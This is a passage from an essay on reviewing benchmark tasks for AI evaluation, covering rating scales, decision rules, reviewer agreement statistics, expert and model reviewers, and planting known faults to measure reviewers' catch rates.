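|---|---|
| Good (3) | 15 |
| Acceptable (2) | 9 |
| Poor (1) | 6 |

The share of poor tasks is more informative than the average rating. The average is 2.3, but a sample with 21 acceptable tasks, 9 good ones and no poor ones would have the same average. In this sample, 20% of tasks were poor, though with so few tasks the true share could easily be anywhere from 10% to 37%. Four of the poor tasks were unclear or underspecified, and the other two dictated too much of the solution.

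The engineers also rated 58 of the grader's verdicts and found 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader had failed an agent for leaving out details that were not in the task description. Shahidi and colleagues used the ratings to assess the benchmark as a whole, so a rating of "acceptable", which meant partly satisfied, required no action. They suggest a filter for underspecified tasks as future work. Only one engineer rated each task, so we don't know how many of the nine acceptable tasks a second engineer would have rated poor.

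*SkillsBench* used ratings in deciding which submissions to accept, and accepted 87 of 400. Maintainers ran several agents on each task that passed the automated checks, then wrote a report recommending approval, major changes or rejection. The report template has a fourth option, "approve with caveats", apparently to provide a class between approval and major changes.

Maintainers also label the changes they request. "Major" changes fix problems such as incorrect tests and unreliable graders, while "critical" changes fix problems such as unrealistic scenarios, synthetic data and instructions written by an AI. The distinction is useful because a contributor can fix an incorrect test and keep the task, but usually has to start again if the scenario is unrealistic. The acceptance rate doesn't show how many of the other 313 submissions the maintainers rejected and how many they sent back for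 changes but never received again.

### The scoring guide of Humanity's Last Exam

Phan and colleagues gave their reviewers more levels, and a different scale in each of two rounds:

| Score | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Discard | Discard |
| 1 | Needs major revisions, or is too easy | Needs major revisions, or the reviewer is unsure |
| 2 | Borderline difficulty, needs some revisions | Needs minor revisions |
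| 3 | Challenging but below graduate level, may need minor revisions | Very basic, easy to find online or artificially difficult |
| 4 | Graduate level or sufficiently challenging | Not interesting, or a model got it right |
| 5 | Top-notch | Include |
| 6 | (not used) | Among the best in its category |
| Unsure | Doubts about the answer or about whether the question fits | (part of level 1) |

These ratings mix how hard a question is with how much work it needs. In the first round, an excellent question written in French gets a 1 and a request for a translation, which should take its contributor half an hour. A question that is too easy can also get a 1, though its contributor should probably give up on it. A graduate-level question with badly formatted notation has no clear rating, since its difficulty makes it a 4 but the formatting rule makes it a 1, 2 or 3.

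The second-round scores are also oddly ordered. A superb question that needs a small correction gets a 2, while a very basic one gets a 3, so anyone who sorted by score would look at the basic question first. A 3 also means different things in the two rounds. Questions that got a 3 in the first round were usually good enough to include, but in the second round a question that is good enough to include gets a 5.

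The first round sensibly has a separate option for reviewers who are unsure, but that option also covers suspicion of the person who submitted the question, and the instructions code it as −1. If one reviewer gives a question a 4 and another is unsure, averaging without excluding the −1 gives 1.5, which would suggest that the question needs serious work. In the second round, "unsure" and "major revisions" share a level.

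Organisers made the final decisions using written comments as well as scores, so they could tell these cases apart. But someone who later looks only at the scores can't tell how many questions were badly worded and how many were too easy. Separate scores for difficulty and for the revisions needed would have prevented this.

The guide is clearer about faults that disqualify a task. Questions about what is ethical, open-ended requests such as "Explain why..." and anything that a web search can answer all get a 0, however difficult they are.

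### One proposal rated on every criterion

Suppose a hospital ward manager proposes a task in which an agent gets a spreadsheet of 14 nurses' availability and a page of rules, and has to fill a four-week rota with as few agency shifts (shifts covered by outside staff) as possible. One rule is that nobody should work "too many nights in a row". The reference answer is the manager's own rota, which uses nine agency shifts, and the grader compares the agent's rota with it cell by cell. Three agents have tried the task five times each, and all 15 attempts failed.

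The reviewer has written anchors, which are short descriptions of what earns each class. Here the middle class always means "repairable":

| Criterion | 2: fine as it is | 1: a repair that the reviewer can name would fix it | 0: only a different task would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-posed | Every reasonable reading gives the same correct answers | A missing date, unit or rule would settle the answer | Nobody can say what would make an answer correct |
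| Clearly specified | The grader checks what the instructions ask for and nothing else | The reviewer can point to the sentence or test to change | No workable grader could check what the instructions ask for |
| Useful | The contributor can say who needs the skill and when | The work is real, but the task omits an important part that the contributor could add | Nobody outside the benchmark needs the skill |
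| Non-trivial | Agents often fail, for the reason the contributor predicted | Different inputs would make it hard enough, or hard for the right reason | Passing doesn't take the skill, whatever the inputs |

A reviewer who can't tell writes a question mark and what they would need to find out. A task that could be better but is good enough gets a 2. The rota task gets these ratings:

- *Well-posed: 1.* The smallest possible number of agency shifts depends on whether "too many" means more than three nights or more than four. Stating the limit fixes this.
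- *Clearly specified: 1.* Two nurses with the same availability can swap all their shifts, and the new rota is just as good but fails. A program that checks the rules and counts agency shifts would accept both.
- *Useful: 2.* Ward managers do this every month, and a bad rota leaves patients without enough nurses.
- *Non-trivial: ?* The grader would have rejected perfect rotas, so the 15 failures are no evidence of difficulty. The reviewer needs new attempts with a working grader.

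The manager sets the limit at three nights and replaces the grader. An optimisation program then finds a valid rota with eight agency shifts, so the manager's own rota would have failed. Agents succeed in 13 of 15 attempts at the repaired task, and the rating marked with a question mark becomes a 1. The manager then adds part-time contracts and compulsory training days, and agents succeed in 5 of 15 attempts. Most failures come from handling the contracts, as the manager had predicted, and every rating is now a 2.

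If the task had been to write the rota "that the staff will like best", with no record of what the staff want, it would have scored 0 for well-posedness.

### Combining the criteria

Averaging is the simplest way to combine ratings, but it can rank an unusable task above one that can be repaired. A task with ratings of 2, 2 and 0 averages 1.33, while a task with 1, 1 and 1 averages only 1. But the zero may mean that the first task has no correct answer, in which case a model's score on it is noise, while the second task may need three small repairs.

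Bercovich's "make this game more fun" is a task of the first kind. The table compares it with a repairable task and with the question about hummingbird tendons from Humanity's Last Exam, on the harsh assumption that nobody needs the answer:

| | Game | Repairable task | Hummingbird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-posed | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Useful | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Non-trivial | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| *Rule: average of at least 1.3* | In | Out | In |
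| *Rule: no rating below 1* | Out | In | Out |
| *Rule: no 0 for well-posed, and average of at least 1.3* | Out | Out | In |

The first rule is wrong for any benchmark because it accepts a task that nobody can grade. The choice between the other two depends on the benchmark's purpose. Usefulness should be a veto criterion for a test of office agents, but a test of academic knowledge can reasonably keep the hummingbird task. A well-posed task and a fair grader should always be veto criteria, because without them the score has no meaning.

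Thresholds work similarly with finer scales. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a benchmark of laboratory procedures, at least two scientists with doctorates rated each task on five aspects. The final 149 tasks all had one of the top two ratings for relevance, scientific soundness, rubric accuracy and overall quality. The fifth aspect, the rubric's depth of reasoning, had no minimum, so a task could stay if its rubric was somewhat shallow, but deep reasoning couldn't make up for an inaccurate rubric.

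Ryu and colleagues tried both approaches on their peer-review criticisms. Under the strict rule, one false premise made the whole criticism misinformed. The other rule averaged the premises' truth ratings, weighted by the triviality scale so that trivial premises had no effect. Suppose the truth ratings are 5, 4 and 1 and the weights are 0, 1 and 2. The plain average is 3.3, but the weighted average is (4 + 2)/3 = 2, which is closer to the strict verdict. Language models agreed with human ratings more under the strict rule than on individual premises, while weighting improved agreement little or slightly reduced it. The comparison is a bit unfair because the team measured agreement differently for the two rules. People and models also disagreed about which premises were trivial, which is a good reason not to base a formula on those ratings.

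Vetoes can also remove good tasks, because reviewers make mistakes. If three reviewers each rate four criteria, and each rating has a 5% chance of being a mistaken veto, a flawless task survives with probability 0.95¹², or 54%. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, contains the same calculation for an agent that has to pass 12 checkpoints. This helps explain why agents earned 23% to 44% of the points on that benchmark but completed fewer than 4% of the tasks. OpenAI's SWE-bench filter could also remove good items by mistake, because one severe label was enough to exclude an item.

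Requiring two reviewers to agree on a veto would nearly eliminate accidental rejections, but it would let more bad tasks through. If each reviewer independently notices a fatal fault 70% of the time, at least one of two will notice it 91% of the time, but both will notice it only 49% of the time. A better rule is that a single 0 stops the task until a second person has looked at the specific fault, because confirming that a question has no answer is much easier once somebody has explained why.

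*BioEVAL* requires at least three experts to vote on each question and two thirds of them to agree on whether it needs any change. If they agree that it does, the organisers compare the votes for revision and removal, and a tie leads to revision. If six experts split evenly between retaining, revising and removing a question, a simple count would be tied, but under this rule the question is revised because four of the six want a change. A weakness of the method is that it counts experts who answered a question without comment as voting to retain it, although they may not have looked for faults.

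For the anchors in the rota example, a project needs no average at all:

1. If a veto criterion has a confirmed 0, reject the task.
2. If any rating is a question mark, get the missing information.
3. If any rating is a 1, send the task back and name the repair.
4. Otherwise, accept it.

Averages are still handy for choosing among tasks that have already passed, for instance when a field has too many.

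### Revise and resubmit

The third step only works if somebody checks the repair, because a heavily repaired case is practically a new task. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), a first physician could approve, edit or reject invented medical cases, and half of the edited cases had at least 42% of their words changed. A second physician could only approve or reject, and 50 of the 110 cases survived. Dropping the middle option, edit, at the last step makes sense because editing has to stop at some point.

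*WorldAuditBench* accepts a task only after two reviewers have passed the same version. If the authors change the anomaly or the rubric, they must have the task validated again. This prevents a common error in which one reviewer approves the old instructions, another approves the new grader, and nobody reviews the two together.

*DataSpace* separates reviewing, repair and the final decision. Reviewers solve the task and lock in their answer before they see how it compares with the reference. If there is a disagreement, a repairer prepares a new version, which goes back to the same reviewers, and an administrator records a final decision to accept or remove it. The same reviewers can easily tell whether their complaint has been dealt with, but they now know what the contributor meant, so they may not notice that the new wording would still confuse someone new to the task. Adding one new reader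 to each round would solve this.

Approval after a revision deserves some suspicion. For *PhysAlign* (2026), a benchmark of physics reasoning, a model screened 5,594 generated questions and marked 1,089 for further review. After these were revised, human reviewers checked each one individually and approved them all. The revisions may have been excellent, or reviewers may be lenient with questions a colleague has just fixed. The team kept these questions in a separate pool and didn't use them in the reported results.

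Reviewers should also rate every criterion again after a repair, including those that were fine before. For example, the rota task turned out to be too easy once its grader worked.

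## How far reviewers agree and who should review

Decision rules only work if ratings depend more on the task than on the reviewer. To check this, a project can have two people rate the same tasks without seeing each other's ratings. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of tasks to which both give the same rating, but it is misleading when reviewers accept most tasks.

### Why raw agreement looks high

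Suppose two reviewers each rate 100 tasks as good, middling or bad:

| | B: good | B: middling | B: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good | 83 | 6 | 1 | 90 |
| A: middling | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| A: bad | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 90 | 8 | 2 | 100 |

Reviewers A and B agree on 86% of the tasks, but B found fault with only three of the ten tasks that A did. If both had assigned the same number of each rating at random, they would have agreed on 0.90² + 0.08² + 0.02² = 81.7% of the tasks on average.

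Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.86 − 0.817) / (1 − 0.817) ≈ 0.24

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These two reviewers' agreement is only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect.

Kappa counts all disagreements equally, although good versus bad is a larger disagreement than good versus middling. Krippendorff's alpha can weight disagreements by size, and it also works with more than two reviewers or with missing ratings. It is defined as α = 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the average squared distance between two ratings of the same task and D_e is the average squared distance between any two ratings. In the ordinal version, the distance between two different classes is the number of ratings in the classes between them,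 plus half the ratings in the two classes themselves.

For the table above, ordinal alpha is also about 0.24. The 200 ratings include 180 "good", 16 "middling" and 4 "bad". The distance from good to middling is therefore 90 + 8 = 98, and the distance from good to bad is 90 + 16 + 2 = 108. When nearly every task is good, ordinal alpha barely distinguishes mild disagreements from severe ones.

Corrected figures are also unstable when faults are rare. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had language models write benchmark questions and asked two people to mark any question with a fatal flaw. The two agreed on 97.3% of 146 questions, yet alpha was 0.32. Between them they flagged five questions, so they must have both flagged one and disagreed on the other four. If both had flagged one more of those four, alpha would have been 0.56, and if they had shared no flags, it would have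 been about 0.

The same two people rated the questions from 1 to 5 on four aspects, and ordinal alpha ranged from 0.02 for the correctness of the key down to −0.88 for ambiguity. A negative alpha means they agreed less than chance would predict, but their ratings may still have been close. If one person always gives a 5 and the other always gives a 4, alpha is about −1, the same as if the other always gave a 1. Zheng and colleagues attribute the low values to the two people using the scale differently and to too many ratings near the top, and they based their conclusions only on the fatal flaws.

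Some researchers therefore add a coefficient that depends less on how common each rating is. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of how well models extract reasoning from court judgments, uses Gwet's AC2 because kappa is uninformative when most items get the same rating. For the table of 100 tasks, Gwet's simpler AC1 is 0.85 and kappa is 0.24. AC1 is high because the reviewers usually give the same rating, while kappa is low because they seldom find the same faults. Kappa is more relevant here because the purpose of a review is to find faults, but publishing the whole table lets readers see both.

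Alpha can be high even when faults are rare. Only 12 of the 96 office tasks in EVOCOWORK failed review, but the reviewers reached an alpha of 0.86 because they mostly objected to the same tasks.

### Which criterion people dispute

Agreement can be much better on one criterion than on another, so a project should measure it separately for each. In *OKBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) generated questions from the day's news and had four doctoral students check 200 of them for clarity and freshness. A question is fresh if its answer comes only from that day's articles. About 92% of the ratings included no complaint about clarity, but only 66% passed on both criteria.

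Two students rated each of 40 questions, and they disagreed mostly about freshness. One student asked whether a bill's details count as fresh if the bill was introduced in May but no newspaper reported the details until the vote. Li and colleagues responded by making clarity their main measure of quality, but a sharper definition of freshness would have been better. If "fresh" meant that no earlier public document contains the answer, the bill's details would clearly not count. The students' judgements of clarity weren't obviously more reliable, since they never both called the same question ambiguous.

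In a separate check, reviewers judged whether the source articles supported the answers. Twelve of the 100 verdicts were negative, all from one student who later admitted being unsure of an article's date. When all the objections come from one reviewer, it's worth checking the instructions before changing the tasks.

### Merging three reviews

Suppose three reviewers work independently, and each wrongly flags 10% of sound tasks and catches 60% of defective ones. If one flag is enough to remove a task, they remove 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of sound tasks and 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% of defective ones. Requiring a majority vote lowers these rates to 2.8% and 64.8%.

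The last column of this table assumes that 10% of the proposals are defective. In the last row, a specialist looks at every flagged task and judges it correctly 95% of the time.

| Rule | Sound tasks removed | Defective tasks caught | Defective share of accepted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10% | 60% | 4.7% |
| Any flag removes the task | 27.1% | 93.6% | 1.0% |
| Two of three must flag it | 2.8% | 64.8% | 3.9% |
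| All three must flag it | 0.1% | 21.6% | 8.0% |
| Any flag leads to a second look | 1.4% | 88.9% | 1.2% |

A majority vote of three reviewers catches hardly more defects than a single reviewer does. The two extra reviewers help almost entirely by keeping sound tasks from being rejected. A project with far more proposals than it needs can remove every task that any reviewer flags, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench. If good tasks are scarce, the second look by a specialist is the best of these rules, but the specialist has to examine about a third of all proposals.

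This all assumes that the reviewers make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that 30% of defects are invisible to all three. This could happen if they all read the reference solution first and don't consider others, which is probably how the get_annotation task got past three developers. Each reviewer still catches 60% of all defects, by finding six out of seven of the visible ones. Removing every task that any reviewer flags now catches only 69.8% of defects instead of 93.6%, and adding more reviewers of the same kind could not raise this above 70%.

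The shared blind spot would, however, make the agreement figures look better. Two reviewers who make independent mistakes give the same verdict on 52% of defective tasks. That rises to 83% when they share the blind spot, with both catching 51% of the defects and both missing 31%. Reviewers can therefore agree often and still miss many defects, and a third reviewer is most useful if they look at the task differently.

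### Random reviewers, experts and task builders

Bercovich thinks an earlier generation of Terminal-Bench went wrong by assigning reviewers at random. The reviewers were good and had made tasks themselves, so they could spot missing metadata or untidy instructions. But they often didn't know the field well enough to see that the idea behind a task was bad, so task authors ended up with tidier versions of bad tasks.

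Experts in the field are very good at finding problems, but in Bercovich's experience they can rarely certify that a task is correct. Certifying a task requires anticipating the many legitimate ways an agent could reach the answer and the ways it could get the points without doing the work. A cardiologist who has never written a grader has had little reason to think about either. Bercovich therefore wants reviewers who could solve the task themselves and have written a benchmark task before.

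This seems right, although it rests on one project's experience and Bercovich gives no figures. It also makes reviewers hard to find, because only a handful of people may be able to solve a specialised task, and few of them will have built a benchmark task.

GPQA, a 2023 set of difficult science questions, tested expertise more strictly than a rating would by having experts answer the questions. Those with or working towards a doctorate in the same field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, despite spending over half an hour per question with access to the web. Attempting a question provides evidence that rating it doesn't, because an expert who arrives at a different answer has either made a mistake or found one in the question. This method is less informative for agent tasks, where an expert can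 solve the task without noticing that the grader would reject somebody else's solution.

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) comes close to Bercovich's ideal. The benchmark consists of 56 research projects, selected from 182 submissions, that physicists had carried out themselves. The organisers invited contributors to review other people's tasks once their own had passed a first check of its origin and quality, so reviewers had built a task, though not necessarily one that had been accepted. Most reviewers were doctoral students (47%) or had doctorates (37%). The organisers met each new reviewer individually and audited their first review.

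Reviewers checked that the instructions didn't give away anything a competent physicist should work out, and that the rubric contained insights only someone who had done the research would have. They also read the records of at least three attempts by strong agents, looking for unfair failures and undeserved passes. A team of six physicists made the final decision.

Even this process missed some faults. Contributors and organisers later examined all 168 attempts by GPT-6 Astra on the accepted tasks and found that nine had failed unfairly. The agent had officially passed 25 attempts, so these nine were only 6% of its failures but about a quarter of the 34 attempts that deserved to pass. The organisers repaired the tasks in which they found design faults and reran or regraded the affected attempts.

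Contributors had a possible conflict of interest because they wrote the first explanation of why agents failed the tasks they had submitted. Someone who is proud of a hard task may prefer to blame the agent. The organisers checked every explanation against the records, which is a sensible safeguard.

### Writing for the reviewer

Reviewers also change what authors write. Bercovich finds that authors tend to adjust a weak idea to please the reviewer, and that this gets worse when a model writes the feedback and the author uses another model to address it. An author who accepts every suggestion from an AI ends up "hill climbing toward a hard task that is too artificial". If serious objections continue after two or three rounds, the idea itself may be at fault.

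Bercovich's alternative is for one reviewer to follow a task from idea to acceptance, starting with a conversation of about fifty minutes. The reviewer learns which files matter, out of perhaps hundreds, and can stop a bad idea before anyone builds it. Some tasks took months and well over forty hours of joint work.

The reviewer loses independence under this arrangement. After forty hours, the reviewer is practically a co-author and will find it hard to reject the task, so the final version needs a new reader, just as a repaired task does.

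### What model reviewers look for

Model reviews cost far less than human reviews. In *OKBench*, GPT-4.1 checked 2,350 questions for $1.73. How useful such reviews are depends on what the model is asked to do.

The item judge in *BenchBench* sees a question, its answer key and a few models' answers, and picks one of four labels: clean, not well posed, gold incorrect (the key is wrong) or ambiguous. The labels overlap, since an ambiguous question is usually not well posed either, and there is no label for when the judge is unsure. The judge is also told not to explain its choice, so a contributor whose question is labelled ambiguous would have to guess which word caused it. These labels can be used to filter a large collection of questions but are of little use for repairing them.

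*Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues, 2026) uses ten yes-or-no criteria to check existing Arabic benchmarks for a leaderboard called QIMMA. The criteria cover readability, spelling, grammar, clarity, completeness, the form of the answer, whether it answers the question, factual accuracy, terminology and overall coherence. Two models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3, rate each item. If either gives an item fewer than seven points out of ten, or the two disagree strongly, native speakers decide.

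The process removed 588 of about 52,200 questions (1.1%), 436 of them from one benchmark, ArabicMMLU. Many had garbled text, missing answers or references to tables that weren't there.

Adding up the points makes the process weak at finding wrong answer keys. A fluent question with a wrong key might fail on factual accuracy and on whether the answer fits the question, but it would still get eight points and pass without human review unless the two models disagreed strongly. The models also have to give the point for factual accuracy whenever they are uncertain. Garbled text, by contrast, automatically loses seven points. The 1.1% is therefore a better estimate of the share of visibly broken questions than of the share of bad ones. Having a native speaker review every item that gets a zero for its answer would fix much of this.

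A more thorough audit had very different results. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect the files of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model rated each fault as 2 (major, making the task unsolvable) or 1 (minor, something an expert could get around), with 0 for no fault, and had to cite the file that supported the claim. It reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. These are mostly different benchmarks from QIMMA's, but much of the gap surely comes from the instructions given to the reviewing models, so a model reviewer's percentage of "bad tasks" means little without its instructions.

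### Models compared with people

In some direct comparisons, models agree with human reviewers about as closely as the humans agree with each other. For *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), two computer science students and a model rated the same 20 tasks from 1 to 5 on four aspects. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.90 between the students and 0.88 to 0.89 between the model and each student. But 20 tasks is a very small sample, and the result doesn't show how many defects any of the three would have missed.

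Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, compared how well three language models, single people and majority-vote panels chose the acceptable sentence in English minimal pairs. A minimal pair consists of two nearly identical sentences, only one of which is supposed to be acceptable. About 20 people had judged each of the 348 pairs. For 19 pairs, no more than half of the judges chose the intended sentence, so the answer key for those pairs is doubtful. Tang and Qu scored the models, individuals and panels against human judges outside the panels.

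| Reviewer | Agreement with the human majority | Doubtful keys found | Flags that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 87% | 47% | 16% |
| Three people | 92% | 46% | 26% |
| Five people | 93% | 44% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95% | 9% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 94% | 17% | 21% |
| All three models | 95% | 11% | 29% |

Each model agreed with the majority more often than a panel of five people did, but found fewer than half as many doubtful keys as one person. The models agreed so often because they nearly always accepted the key, which is usually right. Combining them didn't help, as one would expect if they miss the same doubtful keys. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 19 doubtful pairs. On a larger French set, the models came much closer to a single person (38% to 46%, against 50%).

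When the models rated each sentence separately, they found more doubtful keys but also flagged many good pairs. The good pairs that Gemini flagged tended to be ones that other models find hard. Across the English and French sets, ten other language models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on them than on the good pairs Gemini accepted. Removing everything Gemini flagged raised the ten models' scores by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of pairs at random made no difference. One person also tended to flag pairs that models find hard, but the gap was smaller, at 13.7 points.

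A model reviewer is therefore likely to discard some good items because models get them wrong. Humanity's Last Exam had the opposite bias, favouring items that models got wrong and letting in bad ones. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed, so the main damage is to absolute scores.

Models do better when they have to find evidence instead of giving an opinion. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues built an auditor that independently found 14 of the 21 faults for which the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed repairs, or 17 counting partial matches. On two scientific benchmarks, an earlier Claude model found 63% and 83% of the faults that experts had listed. Only 41% to 50% of its reports fully matched a listed fault, though the lists may have been incomplete. The auditor also flagged the get_annotation task, without searching the web or looking up the original fix.

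The difference makes sense. A reviewer can check whether an instruction mentions a function name by comparing two files, and a person can confirm the result in a minute. Deciding whether a sentence sounds natural takes judgement, which a model reviewer may share with the models under test. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro also suggests that agents and engineers can reach broadly similar totals on questions like the one about function names.

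A model's confidence is a poor substitute for this confirmation. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an auditor that labels its findings "confirmed", "likely" or "possible" based on its own estimate of how likely the fault is to be real. The paper warns that these estimates aren't calibrated and that experts still have to decide, so "confirmed" is a poor label. Agreement among several models isn't a good substitute either. In the Terminal-Bench audit, a person disagreed with the automated judges even when they were unanimous.

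### Models that review their own kind

The writer and reviewer of an item are most likely to miss the same flaws when they are similar models. In *OKBench*, GPT-4.1 both wrote and reviewed the questions. Its review was supposed to remove vague ones, but people later objected to a question about how many strains of a virus "updated HPV shots" protect against. A model will often accept in review the same unclear phrasing it produces when writing. If it writes a wrong answer key because it learned something false, a related model may well have learned the same thing.

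Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPM-Bench*, had four models review questions about microscope images that a Gemini model had written. Each rated 200 questions from 1 to 5 on five aspects, such as scientific accuracy and clarity. These are their average ratings:

| Reviewer | Average rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.47 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 4.71 |

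Xiao and colleagues take the ratings as strong evidence that the questions are near expert quality. They give the overall average as 4.08, but the mean of the four averages in the table is about 4.29. Either figure is hard to interpret because nobody knows how these models would have rated a set of bad questions, and the validation includes no human ratings for comparison. If a project required an average of at least 4.5, this set would pass with Qwen as the reviewer but fail with any of the other three models.

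Gemini rated questions written by its own model family higher than GPT and Claude did, but Qwen, which wrote none of them, rated them higher still. Gemini's higher ratings could therefore reflect either favouritism or general leniency. To tell which, each model would have to rate questions from several families, and people would have to rate the same questions.

Some evidence suggests that models favour their own family when grading responses, which is a related job. Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient towards Claude models when the *FrontierPhysics* team had it regrade agents' research papers. When answering questions, models don't always do better on those written by their own family. On English computer science questions in *BenchBench*, GPT models scored 2.6 points higher on their own family's questions than on other questions, while Claude models scored 9.1 points lower. Zheng and colleagues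 note that a family may simply write harder questions.

### Testing the reviewers

A project can measure how well its reviewers, human or model, detect faults by planting known ones. The organisers take thoroughly checked tasks, spoil some by deleting a unit, changing the answer key or adding an unstated requirement to a test, and mix them all in with the ordinary proposals. The share of spoiled tasks that a reviewer flags estimates their catch rate, and the share of untouched ones they flag estimates their false alarm rate. Both rates are needed to calculate a combined verdict from several reviews. If two reviewers miss the same planted faults more often than expected from their catch rates, they probably overlook the same kinds of fault, and one of them should swap places with a reviewer from a different background.

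The estimates will be rough. A reviewer who catches 18 of 30 planted faults has an observed catch rate of 60%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than faults contributors introduce by accident, so it's best to base the planted ones on faults in real tasks that reviewers once accepted by mistake.
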